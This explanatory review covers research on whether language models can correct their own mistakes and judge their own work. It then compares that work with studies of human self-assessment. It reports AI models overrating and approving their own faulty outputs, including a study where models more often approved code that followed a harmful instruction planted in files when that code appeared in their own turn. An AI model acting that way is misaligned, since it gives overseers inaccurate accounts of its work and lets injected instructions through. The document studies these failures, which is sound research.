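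Giving a model the wrong location for its mistake can be worse than giving it none. Li had models name the faulty step in their own wrong solutions, then gave them that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A hint that points to a correct step may lead a model to change that step instead of the faulty one. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, is reported as correcting 8 of 30 errors with hints, up from 5 without.

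### Repairing it

Li also uses those 30 errors to claim that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes because those mistakes are deeper. Under this error-depth hypothesis, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 make calculation errors, which they can fix by redoing the calculation, while stronger models such as DeepSeek-Chat misread the problem or choose the wrong approach.

The evidence is weak. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek-Chat level with GPT-3.5, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap widely. Li classified the errors using each model's own description of what had gone wrong. By that measure, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. The 22% can't be based on all 30 errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%.

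A simpler explanation is that the questions a strong model still gets wrong are harder. If a model usually answers a question correctly, it will probably fix an occasional mistake by trying again. As models improve, such mistakes become rare, and most of the remaining errors are on questions the model would get wrong again. This would lower the correction rate even if the models kept making the same kinds of mistakes. Li tested each model on its own errors, so the models were revising answers to different questions. Comparing them on questions they all got wrong would be a better test.

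Trying to correct an answer that is already right can also make it wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied why this happens in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. On simple factual questions, asking models to review their answers made them waver between answers, both while they were working and in their final response. The models also showed prompt bias, meaning that the wording of the request influenced their answers. Repeating the original question after the request reduced these failures. Since the repetition adds no information, the request may have been drawing the models away from the question.

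Prompt bias lowers accuracy in a predictable way. Suppose a model gets 75% of a set of four-option questions right, and a prompt that encourages it to change its answers makes it replace 10 out of 100 with random choices. On average, 7.5 of those 10 answers were right before and 2.5 are right afterwards, so accuracy falls by five percentage points. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) makes this argument in general form. In its experiments, neutrally worded prompts improved all four models, while prompts that encouraged a change sometimes lowered accuracy.

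*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models repair flawed responses with and without feedback pointing out the problem, which indicates how much repair depends on noticing it. In the more natural examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% and 53%. Without feedback, then, the large model fixed most of what it could fix with feedback, and the small model fixed about half. The figures don't measure how often either model would have damaged a response that was already good.

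Models fail to correct some errors even with very good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models remained 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

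Jiang and colleagues examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. They attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the version and the task, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, which they call resistance. They attributed most of the others to flaws in the feedback. Resistance would presumably also include cases where the model understood the feedback but couldn't carry out the calculation.

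On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong, which looks like stubbornness. With four options, crossing off each rejected answer would guarantee success by the fourth attempt. Making models avoid their earlier answers helped, but they still fell short of the target.

Overconfidence doesn't seem to be why models fail to correct their answers. On five-digit multiplication, the average probability that two Llama 4 models gave to the tokens of their first answer was not significantly related to whether they eventually got it right. The questions they missed weren't impossible to fix either, because different models failed to correct largely different ones.

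## Do models favour their own work, and does repetition make it worse?

A model that reviews its own answer may leave a mistake in place because it doesn't detect the mistake or because it favours its own work. The second cause is called self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output higher than equally good output from elsewhere. In a critique-and-revise loop, a reviewer with this tendency will leave bad drafts unchanged or mistake a reworded draft for a better one.

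Much of the research builds on an experiment with news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries and asked which was better. In each pair, the judging model had written one summary, and another model or a person had written the other. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's 50% of the time. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least one model is overrating its own summaries. In the experiment, the shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

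GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell with that ability. The researchers suspect that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove this. They also swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary had their own label, but on the other set the swap had no clear effect. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries changed places, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

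### Deserved and undeserved credit

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the share of votes that a model gives its own answers minus the share it deserves, and split it into two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP).

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the model's own answer really is better. LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the model votes for its own answer in those comparisons. ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when the other answer is better. The first part of the formula measures undeserved credit the model gives its own answers, and the second measures merit it fails to recognise in them.

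Suppose a model has the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. It picks its own answer in 90% of those 60 and in 40% of the other 40, which makes 54 + 16 = 70 votes. Its answer was better in only 60, so its bias is 10 points. The table shows how the bias changes if the model keeps the same two voting rates but faces stronger or weaker rivals.

| Comparisons it deserves to win | Unearned credit | Unrecognised merit | Bias |
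|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 32 | 2 | +30 |
| 60 of 100 | 16 | 6 | +10 |
| 80 of 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the last row, the model looks unbiased even though it still votes for 40% of its inferior answers, so Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP.

Even that 40% may have little to do with authorship. A model often gives a bad answer because the question is hard for it, so it may also struggle to tell which of two answers is better, whoever wrote them. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge votes for those answers 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage points can come from favouring its own work.

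Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the excess disappeared. On one set of articles, GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 47% of the time and for other models' losing summaries about 70% of the time. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries deserved to lose. If its preferences are similar to GPT-4's, the GPT-4 summaries it marked as losers may have been unusually poor, which would make GPT-4 look less biased than it is.

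Some self-preference remained after the check, particularly in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the largest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, though that figure comes from only 50 questions. In Jin and colleagues' test with medical images, described earlier, models were also much more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after adjusting for each judge's leniency.

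When a model revises its own answers, it may not matter why it approves bad ones. If it approves 40% of its bad answers, those will go uncorrected whether it favours its own work or can't tell good answers from bad ones. The reason does affect what might help, since hiding who wrote an answer can't make a model better at judging it.

### Judging blind

Current models also rank their own answers highly when the answers are anonymous. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking that the other seven models gave it.

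All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average place, all judges | Rivals it ranked below itself | Places higher than other judges put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

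GPT-5.6 Sol showed the most self-preference, ranking its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its rivals most often, but the other judges also ranked its answers best.

The researchers compared each model's opinion of its own answers with other models' opinions, because they had not finished their check with physicians. Sol could be right about its answers and the other seven judges wrong, though that can't be true of all eight models at once. The result also doesn't show that models recognise their own answers. A model that favours a certain style or kind of evidence when judging will probably write that way too, and so rate its own answers highly. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

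Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of characters and events. The models then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made them about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

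Seven of the ten models gave their own choices a higher average score. After adjusting for how good each model's choices were and how strict each judge was, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The remaining judges varied a good deal, so an average near zero may still hide differences between them. But the result suggests that choosing something doesn't by itself make a model rate it more highly, and that the preference in Ansari and colleagues' test may depend on the writing.

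### Labels and earlier turns

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They matched selections that each judge had scored similarly when it didn't know their source. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled "another language model" scored about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

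A model in a critique-and-revise loop usually gets a stronger cue than a label, because its draft appears in the conversation as its own earlier turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes it more lenient. Ten models rated computer code and actions such as forwarding an email. The same content appeared either in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, or in the model's own turn. (Psychologists have a similar test for people, in which they disguise someone's own argument as another person's.)

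The models often rated the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In one coding test, AUROC, the chance that a working program gets a higher rating than a faulty one, was 99% when the model rated the code in a new conversation. It fell to 92% when the model rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Ratings rose most for faulty code. In another test, the models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a harmful instruction planted in the files when that code appeared in their own turn. Allowing models to reason for longer did not consistently help.

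In the coding tests, models were much less lenient when another model had written the code, even if it appeared in the judging model's own turn. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' programs could therefore miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues recommend having the model review its work in a new conversation. This is an easy improvement to a self-review loop because it needs no external feedback, although Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh copy of the model will still repeat many of the same mistakes.

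Khullar and colleagues also report that simply telling a model it wrote the code had little effect. Changing the stated author usually moved average ratings by less than 0.5 on a 10-point scale. This is closer to Chae and colleagues' result than it seems, because the shift of about 0.4 on their scale would be roughly 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Labels may also matter more for story ideas, which have no right answer, than for insecure code.

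Models can also give more weight to an argument against their answer when it is presented as their own. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models switched answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when an opposing argument was attributed to their own earlier reasoning, with its content unchanged. In a critique-and-revise loop, the model writes both the draft and the criticism, so leniency towards its own work could lead it to keep a bad draft or accept a bad criticism.

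Models can also favour their own names, which is different from favouring their own work. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems, companies and chief executives. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names. GPT-4o showed no such preference when the researchers used it through an API without telling it which model it was, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. This is good evidence that models favour whatever identity they are given, and the effect extended to evaluations of job candidates connected to that identity. But it is weak evidence about whether a model overrates its own drafts, and in Ansari and colleagues' test, adding the names slightly reduced the bias.

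### What happens over repeated rounds

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of repetition. Six models revised their own work for up to ten rounds on translation, writing that had to include given words, and mathematics. In each round, the model criticised its draft, rewrote it and scored the result. The new draft replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. The study measured bias as the average score a model gave its own work minus the true score.

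One example is a Yoruba sentence about mice. According to the reference translation, the mice are four months old and no longer have diabetes. A perfect translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts one point, and each major error subtracts five.

| Draft | GPT-4's translation, in outline | GPT-4's score | Human score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "At this point", four rats without diabetes have developed it | −11 | −11 | 0 |
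| Second | "Currently", four healthy rats have developed diabetes | −10 | −12 | 2 |
| Third | "Presently", four non-diabetic rats have developed diabetes | 0 | −11 | 11 |

GPT-4 changed "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but never corrected the number of animals or the direction of the illness. By the third draft, it found no errors.

Across the translation tests, the models' scores for their own work rose, but an automatic quality measure based on a reference translation showed no matching improvement. One graduate student also rated a sample of 50 examples from the start and end of the process for three models. By those ratings, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. This was a small check by one person in one language, and all six models tested are now old. Model size seemed to matter, because the largest Llama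 2 model's bias levelled off after five rounds while the smaller models' bias kept growing.

Much of this growth could happen without any favouritism, because the loop keeps the drafts that get the highest self-scores. Suppose every draft is equally good, and the model's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 11 scores, one for the first draft and one for each revision, will then be almost 5 points too high on average. By the graduate student's ratings, GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 points. Selection can't explain the 8 points of bias in GPT-4's first drafts, but those could reflect poor judgement of Yoruba translations in general. Having the same model score the final draft again in a new conversation would help separate the causes. If the extra points came from random errors, most of them should disappear.

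Self-bias also grows when a model chooses among more independent attempts. When Xu and colleagues had a small Llama 2 model pick the translation it rated best, its bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Training a model on its own picks would teach it to repeat these misjudgements.

Bias can grow even while the work improves. In the writing task, GPT-3.5 included every required word in only about 2% of its first drafts but in about 20% by the fifth round, though its own estimate rose much faster. The translations also became more fluent by another automatic measure. A more recent study, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), found something similar when nine models revised literary translations. Most of the gains were in fluency, style and terminology, with less improvement in faithfulness to the original, which a reader who doesn't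 know the source language can't judge.

GPT-4 translated the sentence about mice much better when Xu and colleagues gave it outside feedback. The feedback came from a program that had the reference translation and marked the type, location and severity of each error, but didn't supply the correction. The score from human raters rose from −11 to −2 and then −1.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) measured how much answers changed as three small models revised them ten times, in 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. Without outside help, the change between drafts fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at the third round, after which the change between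 drafts rose by 28%.

DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on reflection without outside evidence. The accuracy figures fit that view, but the drop in editing is weak support. A model that has reached the right answer should also stop changing it, and the models were instructed not to add new information, which would discourage large edits. The study didn't measure self-scores or confidence, so it doesn't show that the models became more satisfied with their work.

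### Scoring a draft and checking a rule

The bias may be small or absent when a model only has to decide whether a correction satisfies a clear rule. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-range models write texts under instructions such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. When a draft broke an instruction, a program found an edit that fixed the problem without breaking any other instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

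Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. If models defended their own work, they should have rejected more of the edits to it than other models did. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so it could easily be zero. When models did reject an edit to their own draft, they nearly always gave a specific objection, such as that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

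Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. Author models from all four families rejected about 15% of edits, but the rejection rate of the models they were compared with ranged from 9% to 44%. Strict comparison models could therefore have hidden some defensiveness in the author models. The test also gave the models a ready-made correction, while in self-revision they would have to notice the problem first.

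Still, there is good reason to expect less bias with a rule against commas than with Xu and colleagues' translations. To score a translation, a model has to judge how much each fault matters, and it may rely on the same preferences and misreadings that shaped its draft. Checking for commas requires almost no such judgement, and a comma is easy to see on a second reading.

Models can still favour their own work under an objective standard if they can't easily apply it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met individual requirements, and used programs to determine the correct verdicts. On the same kind of writing instructions that Guey and Bougault used, most judges were slightly more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically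 significant for only two judges.

On programming problems, the judges had to say whether a program would pass each test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly say a program would pass a test it failed when GPT-5 had written the program itself. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so the large ratio may reflect few mistakes. When the problems were split into four groups by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of them. Pombal and colleagues treat this as self-preference, but GPT-5 may have repeated the oversights it made when it wrote the programs.

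## How accurately do people judge their own work?

Psychologists usually test how well people judge themselves by comparing people's ratings of their own ability with a test score, a teacher's mark or a supervisor's assessment. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of such comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rating and performance. One of the 22, by Mabe and West (1982), found the same correlation across 55 psychology studies.

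A correlation of 0.29 means self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating performs better 59% of the time. Someone who rates their ability higher than 84% of people rate theirs can expect to perform at about the 61st percentile.

The correlation doesn't show whether people overrate themselves. If everyone added 20 points to their self-rating, the correlation would still be 0.29. In this respect it is closer to resolution than to calibration, although it compares different people rather than one person's answers.

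Some of the mismatch may come from the standard that self-ratings are compared with. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis covering almost 38,000 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings. But a supervisor sees only part of the work, so a disagreement doesn't prove the employee is wrong. In ten of the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan reviewed, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

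### What makes self-ratings more accurate

The correlation varies a good deal between skills. The last column below follows from the correlations, again assuming bell curves.

| Skill | Correlation | How often the person with the higher self-rating performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Reading nonverbal cues | 0.09 | 53% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Work skills | 0.26 | 58% |
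| Sport | 0.31 | 60% |
| Academic ability | 0.33 | 61% |
| Foreign languages | 0.63 | 72% |

Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains the extremes. Language learners constantly find out whether they have used the right word, while people who guess whether someone is lying rarely learn the truth. The language figure may be too high, though, because it comes from one meta-analysis of about 2,500 people. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers more than 68,500 people, reports a correlation of 0.47. It also reports that accuracy depended on the criteria learners used and whether they had been trained to assess themselves.

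People judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific. A basketball player can probably judge their free throws better than their "athleticism", which they can define by whichever sports they are good at. Across seven meta-analyses, the average correlation with performance was 0.28 for specific self-ratings and 0.18 for general ones. It was also higher for familiar tasks than unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26) and for simple tasks than very complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). The last two comparisons each use only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

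People rate themselves about as accurately before doing a task (a correlation of 0.27 with their performance) as after it (0.29). One possible reason is that people who already think they are bad at something find it harder while doing it, even when they perform as well as everyone else.

Students judge their own work somewhat more accurately than people do on average. Falchikov and Boud (1989), in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, compared students' marks with their teachers' and found an average correlation of 0.39, with individual results ranging from 0.05 to 0.82. Agreement was closer in science subjects, in advanced courses and in better-designed studies. Agreement may be closer in advanced courses because students have had more practice, or because weaker students have dropped out. Shared criteria probably help. Parra León, Pantoja Vallejo and Nelson, in *Variability In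 The Accuracy Of Self-Assessments*, found a strong correlation when they controlled for the criteria, rubric and scales that students and teacher used.

Professional training doesn't guarantee accurate self-assessment. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies of doctors and similar professionals, which contained 20 comparisons between self-ratings and outside measures. Thirteen comparisons showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one. In one study, 93 clinicians practised knee injections on a model, and the more confident ones tended to perform worse. One of the seven positive results is doubtful, because the doctors in that study who thought they were best at detecting patients' hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues.

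Many of these studies were small, and their methods varied too much for the researchers to combine the results into one figure. Specific questions didn't always make self-ratings more accurate. In a study of 12 trainees assessing dementia, self-ratings matched the observers' on six of seven broad aspects of performance but on none of 17 specific behaviours.

### Are the least skilled the least aware?

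According to the Dunning–Kruger effect, people with little skill in an area greatly overestimate how well they do in it. The effect is named after Kruger and Dunning, who tested students on humour, grammar and logic in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). In the humour test, students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students also estimated how they had done compared with their peers. Across four studies, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

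Kruger and Dunning argue that this happens because people who lack a skill make more mistakes and also lack the knowledge to recognise them. According to Fortune (2023), the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of the other students, and the highest scorers thought they had beaten 68%. The least skilled were therefore slightly less confident than the most skilled, although popular accounts often imply the opposite.

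Critics argue that statistics alone could produce most of this pattern. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, whatever their score, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would guess 53 points too high on average. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would guess 23 points too low. The low scorers would look much less self-aware than the high scorers, even though no student in this example has any insight into their own performance.

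Two effects combine here. One is regression toward the mean: when two measures are imperfectly correlated, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. The other is the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, which increases the error among low scorers and reduces it among high scorers. But this argument doesn't show that people judge themselves accurately. If the lowest and highest scorers give nearly the same estimate, most students' estimates must be poor predictors of their scores.

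Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs that these two effects couldn't produce. If less able people have less insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the general trend, and the trend itself may bend. They had 929 people rate their own intelligence and take a test in which they completed visual patterns. They found neither sign, and the correlation between intelligence and the size of people's errors was −0.05. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier research suggested.

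Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how the two researchers converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers treated each box as five IQ points, so box 20 became a self-rated IQ of 135, which is higher than 99% of people have. Hiller thinks someone who marked box 20 more likely meant that they were smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion exaggerates errors among more intelligent people and hides errors among less intelligent ones. Hiller hasn't shown that participants thought this way or that a different conversion would change the result. But the most intelligent participants overrated themselves on average, which is unusual in this research and fits the objection.

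Low scorers can also overestimate their results more without being any worse at spotting mistakes. The blog Replication Index points out that people who make more mistakes have more to miss. Suppose two students each notice half of their mistakes and never doubt a right answer. The one who gets 90 out of 100 misses five mistakes and expects 95, which is five points too high. The one who gets 40 misses 30 and expects 70, which is 30 points too high.

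There is still some evidence that weaker performers are worse at detecting errors. McConnell, Regehr and colleagues (2012) found stronger evidence among high performers that examinees accurately monitored their knowledge from question to question. So the double burden is probably real for some skills, but the 50-point gap in Kruger and Dunning's studies is a poor measure of its size.

### Judging one answer at a time

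People are often better at telling which of their answers are wrong than at rating their overall ability. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions for money. They lost money for wrong answers but could skip questions at no cost. When they later had to answer every question, they were much less likely to be right on the ones they had skipped. People also give less precise answers when they are unsure, such as saying the Berlin Wall fell between 1985 and 1995 instead of naming a year.

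People can also show doubt through their behaviour. Eva and Regehr, who study medical education, found that people took longer to answer questions they were about to get wrong, and could avoid questions they were likely to miss. In another study, Agrawal, Norman and Eva found that medical students accurately judged their chances of answering individual multiple-choice questions correctly.

In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, about 3,400 people compared numbers of dots. Their average confidence in their individual choices was related to their accuracy, but their overall ratings of how they had done were not. However, the task was easier for some people than for others, so accuracy may be a poor measure of their skill.

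People can judge a single answer more easily than their overall ability, partly because they can notice how quickly the answer came and whether another seemed plausible. To rate their overall ability, they have to remember many past performances and guess how other people would have done.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. A modest expert and a boastful beginner lower the correlation between people's self-ratings and their performance, even if each knows which of their own answers are doubtful. Studies of individual answers avoid this problem, but they can make people look more self-aware than they are. Some questions are hard for nearly everyone, so a person can judge their answers well just by recognising hard questions, without knowing anything about their own strengths.

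### Why it helps to wait

People judge what they have learned more accurately after a delay. In a typical experiment, a person studies pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "tree", and estimates, either straight away or after a delay, how likely they are to remember the second word when they later see the first. Nelson and Dunlosky showed in 1991 that delayed judgements predict later memory much better than immediate ones. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found average correlations with later memory of 0.75 for delayed judgements and 0.42 for immediate ones.

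The usual explanation is that immediately after studying the pair, the person still has "tree" in working memory, which holds information only briefly. The word therefore seems easy to remember, but that feeling is a poor predictor of whether they will know it next week. After a delay, they have to retrieve the word from long-term memory, as they will on the test. If they can't, they have good reason to expect to fail.

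Some of the improvement may occur because judging a memory changes it. Successfully recalling a word makes it easier to recall again, so people may remember some words on the test because they retrieved them while judging. This would make delayed judgements look more accurate without giving people better insight into what they had learned before judging.

People also mistake how easy something feels for how well they know it. In experiments, they expected to remember words better when the words were in larger type or louder, although neither affected their memory. People told to ignore this feeling of ease can only partly do so. People know that memories fade, yet when asked how much they will remember after a year, they give about the same estimate as people asked about a week. The estimates differ only when the question uses the word "forgetting".

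### Slips and mistakes of knowledge

People often quickly catch their own slips, which are errors in doing something they know how to do, such as typing "teh" for "the". In experiments by Patrick Rabbitt in the 1960s, people pressed keys as fast as they could in response to signals. They often noticed a wrong press at once and corrected it without anyone telling them.

Nick Yeung and Christopher Summerfield discussed the likely reason in a 2012 review. A person under time pressure may press a key before fully processing the signal. Their brain keeps processing it after the press, and the final result conflicts with what they did. No new signal is needed, because the first response used only part of the information already available.

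This doesn't work when the person's knowledge is wrong. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can think about it for longer and reach the same answer. They may even become more confident, because they can recall a lot about Sydney. Fraundorf and colleagues note that people's confidence depends partly on how much they can recall, whether or not it is correct. On difficult questions where most people give the same wrong answer, more confident answers can be less likely to be right than less confident ones.

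People can overlook gaps in their own knowledge. One study in the review by Davis and colleagues asked 17 British family doctors what they needed to learn about caring for dying children. The doctors identified gaps in their medical knowledge but missed eight of the 11 most important needs that researchers found in their diaries. These eight concerned ethics, communication, coping and teamwork.

Still, people can sometimes catch a mistake caused by a false belief if their check doesn't rely on that belief. Suppose a student correctly factors x² + 5x + 6 = 0 into (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, but wrongly believes that the solutions are 2 and 3, the numbers in the brackets. Repeating the method will give the same answer, but putting 2 back into the equation gives 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 instead of zero, which shows the student that something is wrong even if they can't tell what. Doctors often have no equivalent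 check on a diagnosis. A patient may recover despite the wrong treatment or go to a different hospital, so the doctor may never learn of the error.

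## When does revising alone help people, and do the same conditions help models?

Students get no feedback during an exam, but changing an answer usually improves it. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) set out to explain why most people believe the opposite. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues later reported that coders found 3,291 changed answers on 1,561 psychology exams at the University of Illinois. Of these changes, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

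### Changing only the doubtful answers

The students made about two changes each and gained about half a question on average. They gained because about three-quarters of the answers they changed had been wrong. If a student with 40 out of 50 right changed answers at random, about four out of five changes would replace a right answer. These students must therefore have had some idea of which answers to doubt. The exam may also have helped them, because a later question can help a student remember the answer to an earlier one.

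Wirtz and colleagues think people would probably get better results if they second-guessed themselves more often. The exam counts can't show this, because students presumably changed the answers they doubted most, and any further changes would have been to answers they had better reason to keep. In another experiment, students answering part of a college entrance test could mark two answers when they were unsure and say which had been their first instinct. Sticking with the first instinct led to a wrong answer more often than switching did, but this result covers only questions where the student was already seriously considering a second answer. The researchers' practical advice, to change an answer when you doubt it and another seems better, has more support.

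Models also change their answers selectively. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then hid its answer and asked for a final one. The less confident the model was in its first answer, the more often it switched. Its confidence also predicted fairly well whether it was right, with an AUROC of 88%. The paper reports how often the model switched, but not whether switching made it more accurate.

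A model may be able to pick out some of its mistakes and still not improve by revising. In Zhang's tests with yes-or-no questions, 43% of the answers that Llama-3.1-70B changed had been wrong, compared with 11% of its answers overall. That is much better than chance, but changing yes-or-no answers helps only if more than half of the changed answers were wrong.

### Making a second guess and keeping the first

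A second guess can be useful even if it is no better than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1830, then 1780. The guesses are 30 and 20 years off, but their average, 1805, is five years off. Averaging helps here because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the right answer. After a first guess of 1830, any second guess between 1710 and 1830 would give an average closer to 1800 than the first guess.

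Averaging two guesses helps more when their errors are less alike. If the guesses are equally accurate and don't tend to be too high or too low, averaging them multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the mean squared error falls by 25%. If r is 0.9, it falls by only 5%, and averaging a thousand such guesses would reduce it by only about 10%. Someone who guesses again immediately will probably repeat most of the first error.

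Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in 2008 that averaging two guesses by the same person helped more when there was a delay between them. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tried to get a similar benefit without the delay. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. About half then saw their estimates again and were told to assume each one was "off the mark", think of reasons why, and make a different estimate. The others simply estimated again.

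Averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% with the special instructions and by 0.3% without them. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. In the group with special instructions, the second estimates were not reliably more accurate than the first, so replacing the first with the second would have been less dependable than averaging them. Averaging still increased the error for about a quarter of the students in that group.

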